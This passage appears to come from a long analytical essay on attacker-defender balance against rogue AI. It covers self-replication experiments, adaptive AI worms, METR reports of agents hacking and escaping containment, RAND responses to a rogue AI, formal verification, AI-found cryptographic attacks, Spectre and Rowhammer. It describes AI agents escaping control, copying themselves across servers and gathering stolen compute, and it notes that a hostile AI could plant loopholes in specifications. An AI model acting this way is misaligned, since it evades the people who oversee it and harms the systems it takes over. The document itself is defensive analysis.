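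An identical spare might cost the hospital $100,000 and a differently built one $600,000. The identical spare protects well against fires and failed disks but adds very little protection against an intelligent attacker. The differently built one adds $1 million to the attacker's costs, a cost-exchange ratio of 0.6. In July 2024, a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security product accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It stopped airlines and hospitals that had plenty of spare machines, because the spares ran the same product.

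Copies can also hurt a defender who is protecting a secret. Each additional copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives a thief another place to steal them from.

### What a rogue agent would start with

A rogue agent here is an AI system that acts outside human control. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken into other organizations' computers and out of the environments meant to contain them, but considers full escape still hypothetical. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

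METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against security measures, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

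An agent that escaped would start with no legal income and only the computers it had taken over. A 2024 METR analysis, summarized by Longterm Wiki, found no decisive barrier to growth from there. If rogue agents captured 5% of the money criminals make from one kind of email fraud, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought the agents could acquire AI chips without legal standing. Its researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips.

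Legitimate owners have millions of such chips. Suppose they have ten million and the agent has 10,000, a thousandfold advantage. But most of the owners' chips are busy serving customers and training models. If 2% are available for defense, the advantage falls to twentyfold, and if the defense has to cover 20 fronts equally, each front gets only as many chips as the agent has in total. If the agent then uses all its chips on one front, the contest model gives it an even chance there, whatever the value of m. How quickly owners could switch their other chips to defense may matter more than how many they have.

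Stealing resources changes the ratio faster than buying them, because theft adds to the agent's resources and subtracts from the defenders'. In the original case, the defenders have 100 units and the agent has one. If the agent steals one unit, the ratio falls from 100 to about 50. If it steals ten, the ratio falls to about 8, and with 20 fronts and m = 1, the agent's chance of success rises from 17% before the theft to 71%.

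An attacker can also use stolen machines to steal more. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an experimental worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, on an isolated network. The worm planned its attacks with an AI model that ran on the computers it had taken over, so the attacker paid nothing for each new infection. No defense can pass Nitze's test in that case, because it would have to cost less than nothing. Defenders instead have to make infections fail or remove them quickly. In a week the worm spread to an average of 62% of the 33 machines, though the researchers had given each machine a common vulnerability.

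*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. GPT-5.4 and the small open model Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%. The Claude and GPT agents installed an open Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. In another test, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of three new machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

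That is less than an hour per copy. If every copy could keep making new ones at that pace, the agent would multiply 128-fold in under seven hours, enough to cancel a hundredfold advantage in computing power. Real growth would be slower, because each server in the experiments had one easy flaw and no defensive layers, and most computers don't have a chip that can run a capable model. Growth also requires each copy to produce more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. But newer models are more capable than the ones in these tests, so the success rates are better treated as a minimum for what agents can do now.

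The agent is much weaker in the physical world. It would have to hijack machines or persuade people to act for it, while its opponents already own the power stations, the chip factories and the buildings that house its computers.

### Using what the defenders own

Defenders who own the infrastructure may still be unable to use it against an agent that has already spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers a scenario in which a rogue AI is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

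Nuclear explosions in space would send out electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that it would take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. Even then the effect would be uncertain, since a windowless metal-sided building cuts the pulse's field tenfold and data centers may be well shielded. The pulses could also wreck the electrical grid that people would need to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

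The internet's redundancy makes it hard to shut down, which here helps the agent. More than 1,500 exchange points connect the world's networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the agent could look for other routes. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would be easier, because it depends on 13 root servers whose operators are mostly American, but a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Any shutdown would only contain the agent, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

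Vermeer's third option was specialized AI with its agency removed or restricted, which is close to a bounded service. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it. Vermeer thought such tools were more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He doubted that a hunter/killer could be both effective and controllable, because a less constrained opponent might outcompete it.

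The hunter/killer's advantage would be computing power. It could have whole data centers to itself, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for processing time on scattered devices and get past their defenses. Vermeer suggested that this might make up for the constraints, if capability depends on available computing power. This assumes that m is high and that the rogue AI hasn't already taken over the data centers. At this stage the hunter/killer would also have to reach every copy, since any survivor could start spreading again.

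Vermeer's pessimism applies to a late stage and a few responses. He left out cutting power to data centers and isolating parts of a network, which use the defenders' physical control much more directly but work only locally. Governments would have to coordinate to use these measures worldwide, and he concluded that they should plan for this before a crisis. They would also need to identify the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need before they could shape an international response.

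## What can mathematical proof guarantee?

In most of the models so far, extra spending lowers the attacker's chance of success but doesn't eliminate it. A mathematical proof could eliminate it for some kinds of attack, because a theorem covers every possible input, including those that only a superintelligent attacker would think of. Drexler relies on this in his brief remark on hacking, where he credits practical operating systems with "mathematically provable, hence unhackable, security guarantees" and cites the seL4 kernel.

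The method behind such guarantees is formal verification, which means writing a computer-checked proof that a system satisfies a stated specification under stated assumptions.

### A proof about two programs

Suppose a small computer runs two programs, A and B, which take turns in a fixed order. Each has its own 50 memory cells, and each cell holds a number from 0 to 255. The operating system must keep the contents of B's cells secret from A.

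The engineers start with a specification, an exact statement of what they want. "A never reads B's cells" is too weak, because the system might copy B's data somewhere A can read. A better specification compares two runs of the computer that start identical except for the contents of B's cells. If A sees exactly the same things in both runs, whatever those contents are, A can't have learned anything about them.

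The engineers also need a model of the machine, which lists everything that can happen in one step. In this model, a program can ask to read or write a cell, and the operating system refuses unless the program owns that cell.

The proof then shows that no single step can make the two runs look different to A. When A uses one of its own cells, the result depends only on what A could already see. When A requests one of B's cells, it gets a refusal in both runs. When B acts, only B's cells change. Since A's view is the same in both runs at the start and no step can make it differ, it stays the same in both forever. These three cases cover all of the about 10^120 combinations of numbers that B's cells can hold, which are far too many to test.

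Finally, the engineers run a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so people could accept one from an AI system they distrust.

If a programmer had added a "copy" command with no ownership check, the proof would have failed at that command. But if the real computer has a maintenance port that the engineers left out of the model, the checker will still accept the proof even though an attacker can read B's data through the port.

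### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a very small kernel, the core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers, at the Australian research center NICTA, proved that its C code always does what its specification describes. This rules out whole classes of common flaws, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The developers also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules and can keep programs' information separate. For some processors, they extended the proof to the machine code that the processor runs.

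*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and improving the proof tools took another nine. The work produced about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. The kernel runs nearly as fast as a comparable unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message compared with 206.

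seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the theorems to apply. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proof takes about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of startup code on trust. It also assumes that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Network cards and disks can often write to memory without going through the processor, so their drivers need verification too. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing, although one program can sometimes infer another's secrets from how long operations take.

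The guarantees also depend on configuration, since not every property holds on every platform and in every setup, according to the seL4 project. A buyer of a product labeled "seL4" still has to find out which version it runs, on which chip, and what else can access the memory.

### A red team attacks a drone

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. First, professional attackers spent six weeks trying to break into an ordinary small quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

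The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of memory errors, that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. They did not prove all of the code fully correct, although seL4's developers had done that for their kernel. The red team got another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in by radio.

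For the next, harder test, the researchers added a second computer, on which seL4 separated the critical software from an unverified Linux system that ran a camera application. They gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux side, as if it had already broken in. The attackers destroyed the camera application while the drone was flying, but couldn't get out of their partition or disturb the flight. They also failed against a Boeing helicopter with a similar design, whose safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

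This is good evidence that engineers can use proof with less effort by putting a small verified core underneath a large amount of untrusted software, so that a break-in doesn't spread. The US Air Force has since planned to test such software on its Reaper drones, according to *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The tests are weaker evidence about an unbounded agent. The red team was human and had six weeks. DARPA also ruled out physical access and attacks on the hardware, so the tests did not check the assumptions that a stronger attacker would have most reason to examine.

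### Is it "unhackable"?

Drexler's sentence, read literally, is about guarantees, and it holds up well within their scope. If a theorem rules out buffer overflows, an attacker with a thousand times more intelligence or computing power won't find one, however many times it tries. Yudkowsky's point that cleverness is useless against a system with no way of misbehaving fully applies here, so defenders no longer have to keep up with attackers on this class of attack. One proof also covers every copy of the software, as a patch does.

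A proof can show that a model of a system is unhackable, but this holds for the real system only as far as the model matches it. In 2011, researchers who stress-tested C compilers, the programs that turn C code into machine code, reported 325 bugs. Even CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, had some. They were in a part that its developers had not verified and in its model of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct. Six years of processor time turned up no wrong output from the verified part.

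An attacker can also succeed without violating any proven property. The HACMS drone accepts commands from anyone with valid credentials, so someone who steals the operator's key can fly it. A jammer can keep messages from reaching it. In the program's last phase, the researchers added a verified "geofence", software that stops the drone from leaving a permitted area. But an attacker who transmits false satellite signals may be able to make the drone miscalculate its position.

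Guarantees that involve people are even harder to prove. A bank can prove that its software releases a large payment only after two authorized employees approve it. The theorem would still hold if both employees approved a fraudulent payment because someone imitated the finance director's voice. To rule that out, the bank would need a mathematical model of what its employees can be talked into, and nobody has one. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require a mathematical model of the human body, which nobody has either. In Drexler's program, proof can protect the defensive machines without showing that they defend against the right threats.

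### Cheaper proofs

Full verification used to take so much labor that it was practical only for small programs. At seL4's rate of 1.1 person-years per thousand lines, proving the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take 44,000 person-years, even if larger programs were no harder per line. A 2006 study that Fisher and her colleagues cite estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts.

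AI systems are well suited to this work because the checker rejects their mistakes. In September 2025, a team that included the physicist Max Tegmark published a benchmark for "vericoding", in which an AI model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The models tested succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in the Rust-based Verus, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the argument. On an older set of Dafny problems that required only the proof, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The programs were small, but today's models are much stronger than the ones tested.

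A larger example came in early 2026, when Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in that language. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then had an AI agent test the new library with many malformed inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, which all Lean programs depend on, and a way to crash a file reader that nobody had verified. As with CompCert, the flaws were outside the verified code, but this time an AI system had done most of the proving.

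If AI cut the labor of writing proofs a hundredfold, the Linux estimate would fall to 440 person-years, which is within reach of a large company. The software would still need a specification, and for many programs writing one is the hard part. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof may find such a loophole by accident, and a hostile one could leave it there on purpose. People therefore have to read the specification even if they never read the proof. Fisher and her colleagues point out that correctness is easy to state for a compiler, whose output must mean the same as its input, but takes far longer to write down for a kernel. It is even harder to state for a web browser that should "protect the user".

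Each time programmers change verified software, they also have to repair the affected parts of its proof. AI could make these repairs routine, which would matter a great deal for services that ship a new version every few days.

### Where the defender's advantage is largest

Encryption gives defenders a bigger advantage than any other technology in wide use. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic, is a symmetric cipher, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, while the defender encrypts a message in a tiny fraction of a second.

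Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's search, so an agent that copied itself onto 128 times as many computers could search keys only seven bits longer in the same time. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit AES keys increases the number of rounds of scrambling from 10 to 14, so the defender does about 40% more work while the attacker's search becomes 2^128 times longer. This ratio is far more favorable to the defender than the cost-exchange ratio of any interceptor missile.

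The security of practical ciphers such as AES depends on the hardness assumption that no attack is much faster than trying every key. Nobody has proved this for any practical cipher. A general proof that such ciphers can resist every efficient attack would also show that P differs from NP, which is a major open problem in computer science. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, but that evidence is somewhat weaker against a more capable kind of attacker.

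The assumption is safer for some codes than for others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that designers of symmetric ciphers can make them as messy as they like. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, needs a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner. People have found only a handful of such problems, and the neat structure of these problems may also contain shortcuts for attackers.

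### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. After HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it.

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, and Mythos found one. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on how to organize the work. One AI agent had dismissed the crucial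 idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The attack cut the expected number of steps to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. It roughly halves the scheme's strength in bits, so the number of steps still grows exponentially with key size, and doubling the key size would restore the original security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which larger keys would have removed. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

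None of this affected deployed encryption. Nobody was using HAWK, and breaking a signature scheme lets an attacker forge signatures, not read messages. The attack doesn't apply to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardizing, or to lattice cryptography in general. Mythos also made an attack on a weakened, seven-round version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. That attack would still require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't work against the full cipher.

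The HAWK result shows that two years of expert review may give little assurance that a scheme is secure. According to the blog post, Mythos used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Any scheme that has had less scrutiny than HAWK should now inspire less confidence.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted a much broader belief about hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The question is whether any assignment satisfies every condition. Trying all assignments takes up to 2^n attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed c greater than zero.

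The new algorithms run in 2^o(n) steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were, for illustration, n divided by its base-2 logarithm, a puzzle with a million variables would take about 2^50,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000, which is far fewer but still too many to run. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the result therefore doesn't show that P equals NP.

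Anthropic's algorithm doesn't break any deployed encryption either. Anyone can write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem with thousands of variables, but the algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). Researchers may lower that threshold, but a useful attack would still have to take fewer than 2^128 steps on the 3-SAT problems that AES produces. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) never guaranteed that AES was secure, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in the cases a cipher uses.

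RSA, an older public-key system, shows that encryption can remain secure without exponential hardness. Its security relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and mathematicians have known for decades how to factor them in less than exponential time. RSA's users responded by choosing longer keys.

The refutation does remove the support for many other results, since researchers had used the hypothesis as a premise to show that various problems are hard. It also shows that a conjecture most specialists relied on for 27 years can be false.

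### Secrets that have to last

By December 2026, the warnings had extended to cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement by three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in current use. The statement described no immediate and widespread threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts agreed there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

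Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical result that, in its words, lowered "our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The result has no practical consequences for today's systems, but the main new standards for resisting quantum computers rely on structured lattices, and the NSA is urging operators of the most sensitive government networks to adopt those standards faster.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* goes further and argues that AI has a realistic chance of proving that every relevant public-key method can be broken. That would be far harder than breaking one scheme, and it might be impossible. If it happened, symmetric ciphers could survive, and people who had exchanged keys in advance could still communicate privately, but strangers on the internet would lose their usual way of agreeing on a key.

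Defenders can replace a weak signature scheme before anyone forges a signature with it, but replacing a weak encryption scheme doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. A medical record sent today may need to stay secret for 50 years, so the hardness assumption has to hold for that long, against whatever AI systems exist by then. As a precaution, defenders can combine two public-key methods that depend on different mathematical problems, as major web browsers already do, so that an eavesdropper has to break both.

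## What happens when an attack is of a kind the defense was not built for?

Defensive services have a limit similar to that of proofs, because each has a stated task and some attacks fall outside it.

An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness. One way to tell a new class from a new instance of a known one is to ask whether a defense that did its job perfectly would stop the attack. A perfect email filter would catch every fake invoice, however it was disguised, but it would miss a fraudulent phone call to a payroll clerk. Whether a class counts as new therefore depends on the defense. Police have known about telephone fraud for decades, but it counts as new for the filter because it is outside the filter's task.

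Optimization can make this worse. Strong pressure to make a learning system compact removes knowledge its tasks don't require, which Drexler counts as a safety advantage. In his example, a machine vision system need not "know" that it makes self-driving cars possible. But a defensive service that knows nothing about telephones can't warn anyone about them, and one with broad knowledge will do so only if someone has made that part of its task.

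### Spectre and Meltdown

A processor's specification defines the result of each instruction, but generally not how long it takes. Designers have therefore been free to use any trick that makes chips faster without changing the results. For example, a chip can start on later instructions while waiting for an earlier one to finish, then discard the work if it isn't needed.

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed how a program can read secrets from the kernel's memory, which it has no right to see. Suppose the program asks for a byte whose value is 84. The processor fetches the byte and starts the program's next instruction before it enforces the refusal. That instruction uses the byte to choose one of 256 pages in the program's own memory, so the processor loads page 84. The processor then blocks the forbidden read and discards the results, but page 84 stays in the cache, a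 small, fast memory for recently used data. When the program times a read from each of the 256 pages, page 84 responds fastest, which reveals the byte. Lipp and colleagues read up to 503 kilobytes per second this way, or a gigabyte in about half an hour.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), published at the same time, describes an attack that exploits the processor's predictions about what a program will do next. The attacker calls another program's code many times with valid inputs, until the processor predicts that a safety check will pass. The attacker then sends an invalid input, and the processor runs ahead past the check and leaves traces of a secret in the cache. The attack can work even when the victim's code has no bugs.

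The processor gives correct results in both attacks, so a test that compared those results with the specification would have found nothing. The confidentiality proof for seL4 would not have helped either, because it does not cover timing.

Meltdown worked on Intel chips made since at least 2010, but *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) traces the features involved to the 1960s and notes that Percival described the risky combination in the mid-2000s. In 2017, Fogh saw the danger but could not produce a working attack. Lipp's team and Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's group for finding unknown flaws, then discovered Meltdown independently. Project Zero's work also overlapped with the Spectre paper.

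Defenders were lucky with Meltdown because a defense designed for another problem also worked against it. Researchers had already designed KAISER to stop programs from working out where the kernel keeps things in memory. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains, KAISER essentially removes the kernel from each program's map of memory, so Meltdown has no kernel data to read. The makers of the three major operating systems prepared versions of it before the attack became public.

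KAISER does not protect against Spectre, which also affected AMD and ARM chips. Kocher and colleagues called any software fix a stopgap and wrote that there was no way to know which code was safe. New instances soon followed. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) described one that its discoverers considered a "minor variant" because it used the same opening. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues found more by working through the class methodically in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2019). According to Randal, potentially any of a chip's predictors can start such an attack, and any of its hidden internal state can leak the secret. A chip with five predictors and twenty places for a leak would have 100 combinations. She concluded that the common fixes, even together, protect against only a small subset of these attacks.

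Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, measured how much defenses against these attacks slow programs down. On a test that makes heavy use of the operating system, the slowdown fell from over 30% on older processors to under 3% on newer ones, because manufacturers had fixed several weaknesses in hardware. For JavaScript programs in a web browser, it stayed at about 20%, because the newest chips were still vulnerable to the attacks involved.

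### Rowhammer

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads one row often enough in a short time, charge can leak from neighboring rows and flip their bits. The program needs no special permission, because it reads only its own memory. But if a flipped bit belongs to the tables that record who may access what, the program can take over the machine.

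*RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the original paper by Onur Mutlu's research group, reports that the group tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and found 110 vulnerable, the oldest dating from 2010. Mutlu recalls in *Retrospective* (2023) that the industry had known of the problem since 2012. One conference rejected the original paper in 2013, another published it in 2014, and Project Zero built the first working exploit in 2015.

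Memory cells lose charge naturally, so computers refresh every cell at regular intervals. The immediate response to RowHammer was to refresh more often, which slows the computer and uses more energy. Manufacturers then added a mechanism that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors, and called the new chips "RowHammer-free". In 2020 Mutlu and his colleagues got around it by hammering many rows at once. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that the mechanism has counters for only a small number of rows.

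The next generation of memory chips had a better version of the defense, but researchers from ETH Zürich and Google defeated that too, on chips from SK Hynix, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). Their attack, Phoenix, took control of an ordinary desktop computer in under two minutes. Memory chips already sold cannot be patched, according to TechRadar's *New Phoenix RowHammer attack cracks open DDR5 memory defenses in minutes*. Tripling the refresh rate stops Phoenix but slows the computer by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites three papers from 2026 that extend Rowhammer to the memory of graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

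### How often do attackers use something new?

Most real attackers succeed with much less originality. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) examined the 58 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using in 2021 and found only two that stood out as novel. Both were part of one attack on iPhones, and one exploited a very ordinary programming error in an ingenious way. About two-thirds of the 58 were memory corruption flaws, a type that attackers have relied on for decades.

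Many zero-days closely resemble previously reported flaws. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that a quarter did in 2020, and Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports 17 out of 41 in 2022. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and again found mostly familiar problems.

This is encouraging for updated services, which should be good at eliminating known classes. But the counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, and an unfamiliar attack is probably harder to notice. Charrier and colleagues point out that vendors have more trouble detecting flaws in a product's design, because the software is behaving as its designers intended, as was also the case with Spectre.

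Attackers have also had little reason to innovate while old methods work. When one target gets harder to attack, they move to another. For example, browser makers have put a lot of effort into sandboxes, which confine the code a web page runs. All the sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues analyzed went through the operating system or the device's hardware instead of the sandbox itself.

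Suppose that 3 of every 100 successful attacks belong to a new class that the defenses were not built for, and that AI services eliminate 95% of the rest. The total falls from 100 to about 8, but new classes now make up 38% of it. An agent that can invent attacks would put its effort into new classes, so their number might rise above 3.

### Limits that don't depend on recognizing the attack

A blocklist blocks only what is on it, so it fails against any attack its designers didn't think of. An allowlist (Yudkowsky's "whitelisting") avoids this problem, and a limit on resources or effects has a similar advantage. If a bank lets no account send more than $50,000 a day, a thief with an entirely new method can take at most $150,000 from an account in three days. But a customer buying a house for $400,000 has to ask for an exception, and the thief will then target the procedure for granting exceptions.

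The defenses against Rowhammer show a similar contrast. A new standard called PRAC counts how often the computer opens every row, rather than tracking a few suspicious ones, and raises an alarm when any count gets too high. A cleverer pattern doesn't help the attacker, because the count rises regardless. Behrens's operating system, Ward, limits what an attack like Spectre can reach. It is built on the assumption that a processor may leak anything in its current map of memory, so it keeps other programs' secrets out of that map as much of the time as possible. This protection doesn't depend on which predictor the attacker fools. On older processors, Ward also eliminated up to half of the slowdown that ordinary fixes cause.

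A limit still has to apply to the right quantity. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports another way to corrupt memory, which acts along the columns of a chip instead of between adjacent rows. Repeatedly opening one row can flip bits across as many as three large blocks of cells, so refreshing only the adjacent rows leaves most of the affected cells unprotected. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) is an attempt to design the first practical protection against this.

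Drexler's plan to bound what an actor can physically do would also block some attacks that nobody anticipated. An agent that can't get the materials for a drone factory can't build a drone swarm, whatever type of drone it designs. The plan is a strong defense against new kinds of weapons that need a lot of metal, energy or machinery. It is much weaker against anything that reproduces, such as the mirror-image bacteria that some biologists fear, because an attacker might need only a tiny starting quantity.

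Someone also has to decide which materials and machines to monitor. Drexler would have the defenders generalize cautiously from the red team's worst attacks, so the surveillance could also miss a class of attack that the red team missed. Crude limits on everything would depend less on the red team's imagination than the milder, well-designed measures he prefers. A society could relax its limits as it learned more, but it would be exposed to any threats it still didn't know about.

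### Could simulated contests find every class?

Drexler proposes searching for unforeseen attacks before they happen, using simulated contests on an enormous scale. He calls for "thorough exploration", which is a little less than exhaustive. He also argues that large surprises rarely come before small ones, so developers will know from experience what kinds of surprise to expect.

The history of Spectre supports him. Randal considers it a small step beyond 70 years of earlier research, and all the ideas it combines were public by the mid-2000s. A superintelligent red team with those papers and a detailed model of a processor would very likely have discovered Spectre before 2017.

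Rowhammer is a harder case. In a simulation where reading one row leaves the others unchanged, a red team could run a trillion contests without discovering it. Someone could simulate the physics of the cells, but *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) identifies inconsistencies between such device-level studies and measurements on real chips. Researchers were still trying to close that gap in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (July 2026), twelve years after the original Rowhammer paper. Mutlu's group learned how widespread the problem was by testing real modules. Drexler's red team could have laboratories, but physical experiments take time and materials, so it would lose much of the speed that makes a massive search plausible.

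Biasing the contest toward the attacker compensates for only some of this. Counting a doubtful weapon as a working one helps only if the red team has thought of the weapon. It is more useful to grant the attacker a result without requiring a method, as DARPA did when it gave its red team control of the drone's Linux system. A society with 50 defensive services could simulate the unexplained failure of each one, then of all 1,225 pairs and all 19,600 groups of three. That would prepare it for many attacks nobody has imagined, if they work by disabling a few of those services. But one flaw in a common processor could affect all 50. No defense survives a contest that grants the attacker everything, so somebody has to decide how much to grant.

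Nor is there a sure way to tell when the search is complete. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Two red teams could do something similar. If one finds a classes of attack, the other finds b, and m are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ (a × b) / m

If one team finds 40 classes of attack and another finds 30, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. But this estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every class is about equally easy to find. If both use a simulator that can't represent ten further classes, those counts stay the same, and the defenders still believe they are missing four when they are missing fourteen. In 2022, Google saw attackers and researchers frequently find the same flaws,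 which could mean either that few were left to find or that everyone was looking in the same places.

Defenders could also track how often new classes of attack are discovered, since discoveries should become rarer as fewer classes remain to be found. In memory chips, researchers described Rowhammer in 2014, a related effect called RowPress in 2023 and ColumnDisturb in 2025. Three discoveries are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the list is nearly complete.

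## How have fixed machine-learning defenses fared against adaptive attackers?

An attacker can beat a defense that never changes by using a known class of attack. Many defensive services will be machine-learning systems, which learn from examples what to block. Researchers have been trying to fool such systems for more than a decade.

Much of the early work was on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. Changing the brightness of each pixel by at most 3%, which a person would hardly notice, can make a classifier label a cat as a truck.

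### Stored attacks and adaptive ones

A developer can test a defense by running it against a stored set of known attacks. This test is easy to run and repeat, but it makes the defense look better than it is. Attackers designed the stored examples to fool older systems, and the developer may have trained the new defense on very similar ones.

The score is also an average, while an attacker cares about the worst case. A filter that blocks 990 of 1,000 stored attacks has a failure rate of 1%, but someone who finds one of the other ten can use it every time. A system can be highly skilled on average and still have such gaps, which is how Go programs have lost to much weaker opponents.

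*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how the defense works. The paper also recommends scoring a defense by the best attack on each input. For example, if three attacks each fool a classifier on a different 30 of 100 images, the classifier is 70% accurate against any one of them. Its accuracy falls to 10% against an attacker who can choose among the three for each image.

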